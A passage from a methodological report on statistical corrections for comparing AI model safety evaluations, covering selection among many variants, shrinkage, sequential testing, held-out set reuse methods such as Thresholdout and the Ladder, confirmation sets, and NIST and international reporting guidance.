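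The lab could run this on its own 40 variants in minutes, since it needs no new model outputs. A was fixed in advance, so selection doesn't bias A's score, and the lab can subtract the estimated inflation from B's lead. If the inflation were 3.2 points, as expected for 40 equally good variants with a correlation of 0.5, the lead would fall from 5 points to 1.8. If the requests are phrasings of the same behaviours, the lab should draw whole behaviours instead of single requests. On one small benchmark with three groups of related tasks, drawing by group raised the estimated inflation from 0.18 to 1.05 points.

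### Separating selection from scoring with repeated splits

Another way to remove the luck is to choose a variant on some items and score it on others. A single split leaves only half the items for scoring, and the result depends on which half. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes SIREN, a method that averages over many splits. SIREN is designed for automated searches that try many prompts or programs with the same language model.

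SIREN starts when the search has ended and left a fixed shortlist. It uses a pool of items that the search never touched:

1. It divides the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
2. It scores every candidate on the scoring half and gives better candidates more weight.
3. It calculates the weighted average of the candidates' scores on the held-out half.
4. It repeats this, ten times in the main experiments, and averages the results.

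To build the confidence interval, SIREN computes how much each item contributed to the estimate, through both the held-out scores and the weights. It then randomly reweights the items thousands of times without rerunning the search.

The lab's 300 requests would qualify only if the lab had fixed all 40 variants before scoring any of them. If early results on the 300 requests influenced which variants it trained later, those requests were part of the search, and SIREN would need new ones.

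Zhang and colleagues simulated 50 candidates of identical quality and scored them on 500 items. The best score was on average 4.3 points too high, and an ordinary 95% interval around it contained the true value only 49% of the time. Every interval that missed the true value lay entirely above it. SIREN's intervals contained the true value in 94% of trials. In a related simulation, two equally good developers each reported their best score, and the one with 50 candidates beat the one with 3 in 94% of comparisons.

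The experiments on real models are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for 11 open models on maths and law questions from MMLU-Pro, using two search methods and four budgets, for a total of 176 cases. The best candidate's score exceeded a common reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and search method, while SIREN was within 0.2 points of it.

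Most of that gap arises because the reference, like SIREN's figure, is close to the plain average of the shortlist. The weights depend on a temperature setting, and at the value used in these experiments, a candidate that scores 10 points higher than another gets only about 11% more weight. In one case, the best prompt scored 32.4% and SIREN reported 21.3%, while a simple split into selection and test items gave 30.4%, which is more useful to a developer who will deploy the best prompt.

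Zhang and colleagues address this in an appendix by comparing each method with a reference that matches how that method chooses. The average errors were then 0.22 points for the best candidate's score and 0.24 for SIREN. This comparison in turn favors the best candidate's score, because it treats the observed scores as the whole population and so counts any luck in them as real quality. The simulations with known true values are better evidence for SIREN than either comparison.

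A lower temperature would bring SIREN closer to the lab's situation, since the lab releases one variant, not a mixture. But the mathematical guarantee requires weights that change smoothly. When the simulated selection picked a single winner from two close candidates, the share of intervals containing the true value dropped from about 95% to 90%.

### Shrinking variants towards their mean

Shrinkage corrects all 40 estimates at once by moving each one towards the average of the group. If $d_k$ is variant $k$'s observed lead over A, $\bar d$ the average lead, $\tau$ the true spread between variants and $\sigma$ the chance error that each variant has on its own, the shrunken estimate is

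$$\hat d_k = \bar d + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(d_k - \bar d)$$

The lab can estimate $\tau$ from its results, because the variance of the observed leads is $\tau^2 + \sigma^2$. This approach is called empirical Bayes because it estimates the prior from the data.

Suppose the 40 variants average 42 failures, a lead of 1 point over A, and their leads have a standard deviation of 1.8 points. With a correlation of 0.5, each variant's own chance error is about 1.47 points. The variance of the leads is 3.24, of which chance accounts for 2.17, so about a third reflects real differences between variants. B is 4 points better than the average variant, and shrinkage keeps a third of that:

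$$1 + 0.33 \times 4 = 2.3 \text{ points}$$

If the true differences roughly follow a bell curve, this estimate needs no further correction for B having scored highest, because the formula already accounts for the luck in extreme scores. It doesn't remove the error in A's score, which affects every variant's comparison with A. With that error included, B's lead could be anywhere from about −1 to 6 points.

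Shrinkage misleads when the variants don't form one group. If B's configuration really works and the other seven don't, the formula pulls B's estimate towards the results of 35 variants that have little bearing on it. A hierarchical model with a separate level for configurations would handle this better.

Bad variants can cause the opposite error. Suppose a few broken early checkpoints raise the standard deviation of the leads from 1.8 to 4 points. With that spread, the formula would attribute 86% of the variance to real differences and barely correct B, although the best variants may be as close together as before. A similar error probably occurred in the simulation by Xu and colleagues, which imitated a leaderboard of 173 models with widely varying abilities. A standard empirical Bayes method removed only 22% of the winner's inflation, compared with about 85% for their resampling method.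 The empirical Bayes method also ignored the correlation between models, so the result isn't evidence against shrinkage in general. The lab should plot the 40 leads before trusting the formula.

With only a handful of variants, the estimate of $\tau$ is very unreliable. It is often zero, and then every variant gets the same estimate.

### Testing while training continues

Labs often evaluate a model repeatedly during training and stop when the results look good enough. Ordinary statistical tests aren't valid when used this way. In the earlier example, checking the results five times as the set of requests grew led to a false-alarm rate of about 14%. Sequential tests stay valid however often the lab checks the results.

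Kotawala uses a test that works like a series of bets. If two models are equally safe, each discordant item is a fair coin toss. A gambler who starts with $1 and bets on these tosses at fair odds can't expect to gain, whatever the strategy, and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The lab can therefore check the gambler's money after every item and declare a difference as soon as it reaches $20.

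To avoid guessing which model will win, Kotawala spreads the starting money evenly over 98 strategies. Each assumes a different probability $\theta$ that only A fails on a discordant item. After $n_A$ items on which only A fails and $n_B$ on which only B fails, the gambler has

$$e = \text{average over } \theta \text{ of } \frac{\theta^{\,n_A}(1-\theta)^{\,n_B}}{(1/2)^{\,n_A+n_B}}$$

For the lab's counts of 27 and 12, this is about $3.60, far short of $20. A split of 29 to 10 would have been enough. So even without the other 39 variants, the comparison of A and B would fail if the lab had been free to stop testing whenever it liked.

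This freedom requires more items. Kotawala calculates that, on the MMLU-Pro leaderboard, the sequential threshold requires 2.15 times as many items as a test of fixed size. In simulations, the sequential test needed on average 1.84 to 2.32 times as many items as a fixed test needs for 80% power. This second comparison overstates the extra items needed, because the sequential test detected the difference in at least 97% of runs. A fixed test with 97% power would need about 1.9 times as many items as one with 80%.

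The test compares *one* pair of models as new items come in. When a lab scores a series of checkpoints on the same 300 requests, each checkpoint adds a new comparison. If training will continue regardless of the scores, the lab can divide its 5% significance level among the checkpoints in advance, even without knowing how many there will be. For example, it can give the $k$-th checkpoint a threshold of 0.05 / ($k$ × ($k$ + 1)). These thresholds start at 0.025, fall to 0.0017 by the fifth checkpoint, and never add up to more than 0.05. Later checkpoints face stricter thresholds, which is a drawback if the lab expects them to be safer.

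This no longer works if the lab changes the training in response to the scores, because the later checkpoints then depend on the items used to test them.

### When the number of variants is uncertain

All these corrections need a record of every variant the lab tried. If the lab tried 40 variants and deleted the results of 30 that failed, Bonferroni will divide the significance threshold by 10 instead of 40, and the resampling method will include only the remaining 10. Xu and colleagues warn that selective reporting and submissions that respond to earlier scores add bias that their method does not remove.

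Choices made after reading the results are even harder to count, because no correction can include comparisons the lab might have made but didn't. If a finding depends on such choices, the lab can test it again on newly collected requests or treat it as a guess.

An uncertain count of variants is easier to deal with, because the lab can report how the verdict changes with the count. The table shows this for A and B, using the exact McNemar test and 39 discordant requests. The fifth column assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the variants' leads.

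| Variants tried | Threshold (Bonferroni) | Split needed | Corrected p-value (Bonferroni) | Corrected p-value (correlation 0.5) | Minimum detectable difference | Is B's lead significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 27–12 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 5.8 points | yes |
| 2 | 0.025 | 27–12 | 0.047 | 0.044 | 6.4 points | yes |
| 3 | 0.0167 | 28–11 | 0.071 | 0.062 | 6.7 points | no |
| 8 | 0.00625 | 29–10 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 7.4 points | no |
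| 20 | 0.0025 | 30–9 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 8.0 points | no |
| 40 | 0.00125 | 30–9 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 8.5 points | no |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 31–8 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 9.0 points | no |

(The 0.35 for 40 variants is twice the 17% chance given earlier, because the test counts large differences in either direction.)

The result still isn't significant if each run counts as a single variant, which reduces the number of variants from 40 to 8. The lab might argue for this count because the five checkpoints from each run are nearly the same model. After correction, B's lead is significant only if the lab tried at most two variants. If three more of the discordant requests had gone in B's favour, making the split 30 to 9, the lead would have been significant even with 46 variants tried.

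## Reusing a held-out set and confirming on fresh items

The corrections for trying 40 variants assume that the lab would have trained the same 40 whatever their scores, but a lab usually looks at early scores before it decides what to train next. Suppose the third variant fails on eight fewer of the 300 requests than the second, so the lab builds the fourth on the third's data. Part of that improvement may be specific to these requests, for example because many of them happen to be about phishing. The scores on these requests have then influenced training, even though the lab never trained on the requests themselves.

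A *held-out set* contains items that the lab keeps out of training and uses to check variants. The lab learns a little about those particular items from each score and uses that information in its next choice. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse. After enough rounds, the variants can perform better on the held-out set than on new items of the same kind.

Correcting for the number of variants tested is not enough when a lab uses all the earlier failure counts to choose each new variant. A failure count on 300 requests can take 301 values, so up to $301^{39}$, or about $10^{97}$, different sequences of counts could lead to the 40th variant. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) count possible sequences in the same way in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. A Bonferroni correction for every variant the lab could have reached would leave nothing significant.

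### What random guesses can gain

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how much information the scores can leak. Suppose an evaluator holds 300 requests, half of them harmful, and keeps the labels secret. A developer with no ability to recognize harmful requests does the following:

1. The developer makes 40 lists of guesses by tossing a coin for each request.
2. The evaluator returns the accuracy of each list.
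3. The developer keeps the lists that got more than half the requests right, about 20 of them.
4. For each request, the developer takes the majority vote of the lists that remain.

By luck, the remaining lists are right on about 52.3% of the requests. Their majority vote is right on about 58% of them, but it would be right on only 50% of new requests.

The vote does better than its members because their small advantages add up. With $n$ requests and $k$ lists, each remaining list beats chance by about $0.4/\sqrt{n}$ on average. The total advantage grows in proportion to the number of lists, while the random scatter in the votes grows only with its square root. For a modest number of lists, this gives

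$$\text{apparent gain} \approx 0.23\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

The table compares this with simply picking the best list, again for 300 requests.

| Lists submitted | Apparent accuracy of the best list | Apparent accuracy of the majority vote | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | 54% | 50% |
| 40 | 56% | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 57% | 63% | 50% |
| 400 | 59% | 74% | 50% |

Picking the best list produces the ordinary winner's curse, and the gain in score levels off after a few dozen attempts. Combining the lists by vote uses every score, and the gain keeps growing. Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 determined the score. The vote's accuracy was far above chance on those 4,000 and about 50% on the other 8,000.

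A lab can do something similar by accident if it builds a keyword filter by proposing rules one at a time and keeping each rule that improves the score on the held-out set. Many worthless rules will improve the score by luck, and these chance gains add up in the finished filter's score.

### Thresholdout

One remedy is to give the developer less precise information about results on the held-out set. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduces a program called Thresholdout that does this. The developer can freely use a development set to build and choose variants, but can access the held-out set only through Thresholdout.

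The evaluator first sets a threshold $T$, a noise level $\sigma$ and a budget $B$. If each query asks for a variant's failure rate, the program works like this:

1. It adds random noise to the threshold.
2. When a query comes in, it checks the budget. If nothing is left, it stops answering.
3. It calculates the variant's failure rate on the development set and on the held-out set, and takes the difference, ignoring the sign.
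4. It draws more noise, adds it to the threshold, and compares the difference with the result.
5. If the difference is smaller, it returns the *development-set* rate. The developer learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
6. If the difference is larger, it returns the held-out rate plus noise, subtracts one from the budget and draws new noise for the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 4 percentage points, and a variant fails on 8% of the development set and 10% of the held-out set. The program will usually return 8% and use none of the budget. If the held-out rate were 16%, it would usually return something near 16% and use one unit of the budget.

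The noise stops a developer from locating the held-out rate by submitting slightly different variants until the answer switches. It also provides *differential privacy*, which means replacing any single held-out item would barely change the probability of any sequence of answers. A developer who sees only such answers can't fit a variant closely to particular items. Each noisy held-out rate uses up some of this protection, so the program needs a budget that limits how many it returns.

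Dwork and colleagues tested the program on data with no signal. They generated 10,000 data points for training and 10,000 for the held-out set, and gave each point 10,000 random attributes and a random label. The simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, picked those with the strongest training correlations, and combined them in a simple vote. With 500 attributes, the classifier scored over 63% on the ordinary held-out set, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. As with the coin-toss lists, the score was inflated because the held-out items had been used to choose the attributes.

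With Thresholdout, the vote didn't overfit the held-out set, and the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 percentage points of the true accuracy, as the threshold of 0.04 allows. In a second experiment, 20 attributes had a real relationship to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

The formal guarantee is far more demanding than this experiment. If the developer makes $m$ queries and wants every answer to be within $\tau$ of the truth with probability $1-\beta$, until the budget runs out, the theorem's simpler condition requires

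$$n \geq \frac{1536\,B\,\ln(4m/\beta)}{\tau^2}$$

For 40 variants, a tolerance of 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the requirement is about 5 million held-out items. Most of this comes from cautious constants in the proof, and Dwork and colleagues didn't intend the theoretical settings for direct use. Without any constants, the requirement is still about 2,700 items, nine times as many as the lab has.

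The lab could use looser settings, as the experiment did, but 300 items are too few for those as well. If a variant's true failure rate is 10%, its rates on two independent sets of 300 typically differ by about 2.4 points by chance. The difference would therefore exceed a 4-point threshold for about one variant in ten without any overfitting, and testing 40 variants would use up a budget of four. In the experiment, which had 10,000 points per set, the chance difference was only about 0.7 points, so the same threshold could separate overfitting from noise.

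### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt proposed a simpler rule, the Ladder, for machine-learning competitions where teams submit many entries to a public ranking. Applied to failure rates, the Ladder compares each new variant's rate with the lowest rate published so far. If the new rate is lower by more than a fixed step, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise, it repeats the last published rate.

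A second version of the Ladder replaces the fixed step with the standard error of the paired difference. Suppose the lowest failure rate so far is A's 15%, and the lab submits B, which fails on 10%. The improvement of 5 points is larger than the standard error of 2.1, so the Ladder publishes 10%. Suppose the lab then submits another variant that fails on 9% and disagrees with B on 8% of the requests. The improvement of 1 point is smaller than the standard error of 1.6, so the lab sees 10% again and can't tell whether the variant was slightly better than B or much worse.

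This rule defeats the coin-toss attack because every record makes the next one harder to reach. Among $k$ random lists, only about $\log k$ set a record, so the attacker has few lucky lists to combine. In Blum and Hardt's experiment with 4,000 labels, the remaining bias was no larger than expected from the best of $k$ random lists. The rule also hardly changed the ranking when they replayed 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition.

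At 300 items, though, the Ladder's guarantee is useless for the lab's purpose. The worst-case error is of the order

$$\left(\frac{\ln(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

which for 40 submissions is 0.32, or 32 percentage points, ignoring constants. Including the constants in the theorem raises it to about 48 points. To bring the 32 points down to 5, the lab would need about 123,000 items. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of $\sqrt{\ln(k)/n}$, which is 11 points here, again ignoring constants.

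These are worst cases, and the Ladder could still reduce leakage in a small evaluation. But a published record is a score selected for being the best so far. If 40 equally safe variants go through the Ladder, the final record can understate the true failure rate by nearly as much as if the lab had picked the lowest of the 40 measured rates.

The protection also weakens when several teams share a set. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A lab with five teams should therefore run all five teams' variants through one Ladder instead of giving each team its own.

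Reporting several scores per variant causes a similar problem. Safety teams usually want separate failure rates for cybercrime, self-harm and other categories, plus a rate of refusals on harmless requests. Each way of weighting these criteria has its own best variant, so many more variants can set a record under at least one weighting. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that the number of items needed in the worst case rises exponentially with the number of criteria. With only about $\log k$ criteria, the number of items needed reaches the order of $\sqrt{k}$, the same as for answering any adaptive question about the data.

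They also attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random rules for sending each prompt to one of two models, then combining the rules that got favourable feedback. One form of feedback revealed the overall score only when it set a new record. The other revealed a submission's task scores unless an earlier submission had beaten it on every task. The table shows how often the attacker's final entry ranked first on the reused items but not on held-out ones.

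| Benchmark | Overall records only | Task scores |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Lite | 1% | 99% |
| HELM Capabilities | 56% | 93% |
| Open LLM | 61% | 100% |
| LiveBench | 76% | 88% |

These were deliberate attacks that used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the others. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

### Returning only pass or fail

An evaluator can restrict the feedback further. *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) proposes a method in which the analyst submits a hypothesis and learns only whether it passed a test on the held-out set, without seeing a score or p-value. The analyst stops once one hypothesis, or a small number of them, has passed.

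If the lab stops at the first pass, it tests a 40th variant only after 39 failures in a row. It could therefore, in principle, have written down all 40 variants beforehand by assuming each one would fail. This makes a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05 / 40 valid even though the lab designed each variant after learning the previous result. At 300 requests, going from 40 attempts to 1,000 raises the minimum detectable difference only from 8.5 to about 10.2 points.

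If the lab wants to keep testing after one variant passes and stop when a second does, the design of later variants can depend on which earlier one passed. This raises the number of possible comparisons from 40 to 820 and lowers the significance threshold to about 0.00006. With 39 discordant requests, a variant would then need a split of 33 to 6 to pass, instead of 30 to 9.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents that modify themselves and test the changes on the same benchmark. The agent learns only whether the evaluator accepted each change, and the method divides the permitted error among all possible sequences of accept-or-reject decisions.

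Pass-or-fail feedback controls false findings but gives no estimate of how much safer the variant is. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest keeping a second held-out set for the final p-value, and a lab could also use that second set to estimate the size of the improvement.

### Why reuse did little harm on large benchmarks

Researchers have reused public test sets for years, and studies in 2019 found that this did much less damage than the worst-case theory allows. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two popular labelled photo datasets, built by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy dropped by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% on ImageNet, but the models ranked in almost the same order. Each point gained on the old set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If developers had been fitting the old test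 items, the later gains should have shrunk on new items. Accuracy more likely dropped because the new photos were slightly harder.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, avoided this difficulty by using 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle normally splits each test set at random into a public part, on which teams see their scores during the competition, and a private part, which decides the winner. Public and private scores agreed closely even in the most popular accuracy competitions, which had up to 35,000 submissions. Among the best submissions, any effect of overfitting was typically below 1 percentage point.

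One explanation, from Mania and colleagues, is that developers mostly try models that make similar mistakes, so a new model gives them little new information about the test items. Among 66 ImageNet models, any two were on average both right or both wrong on 85% of the photos, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Another explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that developers who respond only to clear new records are in effect following the Ladder. Allouah and Duchi's results limit the second explanation to benchmarks with one main score.

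A third explanation concerns how much information a developer can take from the test set. A short description of a model can't contain much information about individual test items. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) therefore estimates overfitting from the length of the description a well-informed expert would need to reproduce the model, if that expert knew nothing learned since the test set came out. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) applies the idea of compression to AI agents that do machine-learning research.

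### Whether this carries over to 300 requests

Reuse did so little harm in large part because the test sets were so big. If a developer's choices take 100 bits to describe, the equivalent of 100 yes-or-no decisions based on test scores, then by a standard bound they could inflate the score by at most about 2.7 points on 50,000 items and about 35 points on 300 items, at 95% confidence.

The calculations by Mania and colleagues also depend on the size of the test set. They show that a developer could use ImageNet's 50,000 validation photos to measure 257,397 models fixed in advance, all to within 1 point, even without accounting for similarity between the models. With 300 photos, the margin for the same number of models would be about 13 points.

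The similarity between A and B helps the lab. They got the same result on 87% of the requests, compared with the 78% expected if their failures were unrelated. But the earlier calculations already allowed for this similarity, and the best of 40 useless variants still appeared about 3 points safer than A.

The Kaggle study provides little reassurance about small sets. Five of the 34 accuracy competitions had unusually large gaps between public and private scores. One of these had 90 public test items, two had private sets of 100 and 209 items, and a fourth had about 4,000 items from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues treat these competitions as outliers, partly because small sets give noisy scores. That makes sense for studying whether developers adapted to the test items, but a lab with 300 requests has the same problem with noise. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 examples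 as a reasonable minimum.

More recently, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026, *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*) directly tested what happens when a developer chooses training settings by their test scores. They trained 36,000 models on two image tasks and three language tasks. In each run they tried 30 settings, then compared the setting that did best on the test set with the one that did best on a separate validation set. Choosing on the test set gave a significant advantage after only about 3 to 13 settings.

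The advantage of tuning on the test set was usually small. On one image task, 48% of runs showed no gain, nearly always because both methods picked the same setting. In 20 of 24 combinations of model type and task, the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. The ranking of model types barely changed when all were tuned the same way. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should feel free to tune on the test set as long as they report it.

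That advice doesn't suit the lab's comparison. Variation between runs can favour either model and averages out over repeated training, whereas the gain from tuning always favours the tuned model. The lab fixed A in advance but picked B from 40 variants using the test requests, and Fregonara and colleagues themselves warn that such comparisons favour the tuned model. On the paraphrase task MRPC, which had about 4,000 examples for training, validation and testing combined, 87% of runs showed a gain, and for half the model types the gain was larger than the variation between runs.

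None of these studies measured adaptive reuse on a safety set of a few hundred items, but the nearest results, described earlier, are discouraging. Verma's search agent scored lower on 500 questions than on the first 36, and Xu and colleagues estimated the greatest inflation on a benchmark with 50 tasks. A lab should therefore assume that reuse inflates scores on a small set until it has checked on fresh items.

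### Two ways to use 600 items

Suppose the lab has 600 requests in total. It could score all 40 variants on all 600 and apply a Bonferroni correction, or it could choose the best variant on 300 and test only that one on the other 300. The second 300 would form a *confirmation set*, which is a set of held-out items used once to test a choice already made.

If each variant disagrees with A on 13% of the requests, the first plan has a minimum detectable difference of

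$$(3.23 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{0.13}{600}} = 6.0 \text{ points}$$

The second plan has half as many requests for the final test but makes only one comparison, so it needs no correction:

$$(1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{0.13}{300}} = 5.8 \text{ points}$$

The 5.8-point figure holds only if the lab has picked the right variant. If only one of the 40 is truly safer than A, the lab will sometimes pick another by mistake. For an 80% chance of both picking the right variant and confirming it, the true difference must be about 6.1 points, by a rough calculation that assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the variants' leads. The plans therefore have nearly the same power.

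They differ in the quality of the chosen variant and in the final estimate. The table assumes that the correlation is again 0.5 and that the variants' true improvements over A follow a bell curve centered on zero with a spread of 2 points.

| Requests for choosing | Requests for confirming | Minimum detectable difference | Average true lead of the chosen variant | Average overstatement of that lead |
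|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | the same 600 | 6.0 points | 3.8 points | 1.0 points |
| 400 | 200 | 7.1 points | 3.6 points | none |
| 300 | 300 | 5.8 points | 3.5 points | none |
| 200 | 400 | 5.0 points | 3.2 points | none |
| 100 | 500 | 4.5 points | 2.7 points | none |

Choosing on 300 requests instead of 600 lowers the chosen variant's true safety by about a third of a point. It also lets the lab get an unbiased estimate of that variant's lead, but only if the lab reports the estimate whatever it turns out to be.

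Unlike the Bonferroni correction, the confirmation test is valid whatever the lab did with the first 300 requests, even if it adjusted each variant in response to the last score, lost count of the variants or tried several judges. Real development usually involves some of this, so I think the split is clearly better for a lab choosing one model to release. A lab that can't settle on one variant could confirm its best three with a threshold of 0.05 / 3, which raises the minimum detectable difference to about 6.7 points.

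Averaging over many splits, as SIREN does, uses the items more efficiently, but only if the variants were fixed before the lab scored any of them.

The lab has already used the first 300 requests and would need 300 new ones to test B. If B's true lead over A equals the shrunken estimate of 2.3 points, the new test has only about a 20% chance of a significant result, and 80% power would take about 1,900 requests. So a failed confirmation on 300 requests would not show that B is no safer than A. The lab also shouldn't pool the old and new requests to gain power, because if selection inflated the old result by 3.2 points, the pooled estimate would still be about 1.6 points too high.

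### Setting up and protecting a confirmation set

Before scoring anything, the lab should assign whole behaviours, and whole attack templates, to either the reused set or the confirmation set. If the items are 30 behaviours in 10 phrasings each, a random split of single requests would put nearly every behaviour in both sets, and the confirmation test would repeat much of what the lab had already learned.

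A program can search for near-duplicates by comparing each confirmation item with the training data and the development set, both word for word and by similarity of meaning. Someone outside the training team should read the closest matches and remove confirmation items that ask for essentially the same thing. This has to happen before anyone sees the models' results, because removing items afterwards can favour one model.

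The lab should restrict access to the held-out items by having someone who doesn't train models hold them. It should also log each run, with the date, the exact variant, who requested it and what information they received. An informal look at a few failures counts as access. If the log shows that the set has already influenced a variant, the lab should treat it as part of the development set.

The lab chooses the variant, the judge and the analysis before running the test once, and preregistration lets others check those commitments. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026), a study of when language models can stop computing early, ran its preregistered evaluation once on a sealed test set. The lab must run *both* A and B on the new requests. New items can be harder than old ones, as the ImageNet study found, so comparing B's new failure rate with A's old 15% could make B look worse than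 it is.

Once developers have read the results, the lab should move the items to the development set, where they remain useful for finding problems, and use new items for the next test. It can write a large pool at the start, such as 1,200 requests, split it at random into four batches of 300, and use one batch per test. If it can't write new items for each test, it can plan a fixed number of pass-or-fail attempts on one batch and stop at the first pass. Five attempts would require a threshold of 0.01 and raise the minimum detectable difference from 5.8 to about 7.1 points.

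**The items are best held by an outsider where possible.** Nakkiran and Błasiok suggested that scientific journals could keep held-out data and return only pass or fail. In July, NIST (2026) launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary blind-test programme for AI models. Outside organizations supply unpublished datasets, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes each model's score with its uncertainty. According to its *FAQs*, NIST will protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material.

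AITE is not yet a substitute for a lab's own safety confirmation set. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests, all based on images:

| Test | Trials |
|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots, tiny semiconductor devices | 641 |
| Checking variants in human genomes | 10,000 |
| Recognizing public safety events | 3,000 |

None of them measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. NIST plans to add tests in other fields, and an organization with an unpublished safety set could offer it to NIST. In the early phases, NIST will choose datasets partly by how easily it can integrate them.

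Having an outside party hold the test items keeps them out of training data but doesn't by itself prevent adaptive reuse. A developer who submits ten versions and reads their published scores can adapt to the hidden items, as Kaggle teams can. An outside group also ran Chatbot Arena when developers tested dozens of private variants on it. An outside evaluator should therefore limit the number of submissions per developer and publish that number next to the score. If possible, it should also run the model on its own computers, because a developer whose servers receive the test requests can record them.

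## What labs should fix in advance and report afterwards

A reader who sees only two failure rates, 15% for Model A and 10% for Model B, can't tell that B is the best of 40 variants, how often the two models disagree, or what else the lab used the 300 requests for. The lab knows all of this and could publish it on one page.

### What researchers and labs report now

The 16% figure cited earlier for statistics in benchmark papers comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025). Bean and colleagues used a keyword search and a language model to narrow 46,114 conference papers from 2018 to 2024 down to 522, which 29 experts then read. Of the 445 that qualified, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Arawjo describes this as the share that report "any statistics", which is slightly broader than what the experts counted.

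The figure is rough because when two experts each coded a sample of 46 papers, their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52 across the questions, where 1 is perfect. The review covers only papers that introduce a benchmark, and 8.1% of those concern alignment, so it gives no direct evidence on how labs compare their own safety interventions.

Anthropic gives item counts and margins for several safety tests in its September 2026 system card, including the 300 election prompts described earlier. On that test a reader can even reconstruct the paired table. If each prompt got one answer, Mythos 5.1's rate of 99.67% means one failure and Opus 5's 100% means none, so the models disagree on a single prompt and the exact p-value is 1. This works only because one model never failed. The totals for A and B are compatible with p-values from 0.00006 to 0.11. (The card is no longer the newest. Mowshowitz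 (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, discusses the one for the models that Anthropic released in November.)

Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, recommends that evaluators comparing two models report the mean difference, its standard error and confidence interval, and the correlation between the two models' scores. It also recommends clustered standard errors, sampling several answers to each question, and a power analysis. Its five recommendations don't cover the number of variants tried, judge error or earlier uses of the test set.

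The card reports final snapshots by default. This is a useful selection rule because a lab that always reports the last snapshot can't pick the one that scored best by chance. The rule gives less protection if the lab uses the same tests to decide when to stop training.

### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026, NIST published NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are voluntary, and the agency took comments until 31 March. Other agencies were still citing the draft in July.

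Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the reporting practices in NIST's draft. NIST asks evaluators to quantify uncertainty, to consider publishing item-level results as well as totals, and to qualify their claims. It names two sources of variation, randomness in the model's answers and the choice of items, and warns that a statistical analysis may miss others, such as prompt format.

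The Princeton researchers object that NIST treats repeated runs as optional. They would require them, because one model may fail on the same few tasks every time while another with the same average fails unpredictably. They also want evaluators to report the worst outcomes and the spread of severity. This second request matters a great deal for safety comparisons, because B could fail less often than A and still produce the most dangerous answer.

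The most detailed guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten members that includes the US, the UK, Canada and the European Union. In NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), published in July, the network recommends that evaluators do the following:

- define what they are measuring before they run anything
- use power analysis to choose the number of items
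- keep a record of every setting they tried and discarded, with reasons
- tune prompts and settings on different items from those behind the final result
- check an LLM judge against human labels on a representative sample
- keep full logs, marked to show whether a run was for debugging, development or the final test

This would cover much of what the lab needs, but the network excludes refusal tests and other safeguard tests, as well as propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The lab's 300 harmful requests therefore fall outside the guidance, although the lab could still follow it.

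The record of settings also has a narrower purpose than a count of variants, because the network intends it for an evaluator who adjusts prompts to bring out one model's best performance. The lab trained 40 models, and the network gives no method for correcting a result for that number.

The network suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation, a rule of thumb that would weaken a small safety comparison. With 300 requests, it leaves 60 to 90 for comparing A and B, which raises the minimum detectable difference from 5.8 points to more than 10. The network acknowledges in a footnote that the absolute size of the tuning set matters more than the percentage.

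Between them, NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute have proposed guidelines that call for confidence intervals and for "error mitigation" with LLM judges, but Arawjo finds that such guidelines often don't recommend methods. A practitioner who follows them by bootstrapping 30 items could report an interval that is far too narrow.

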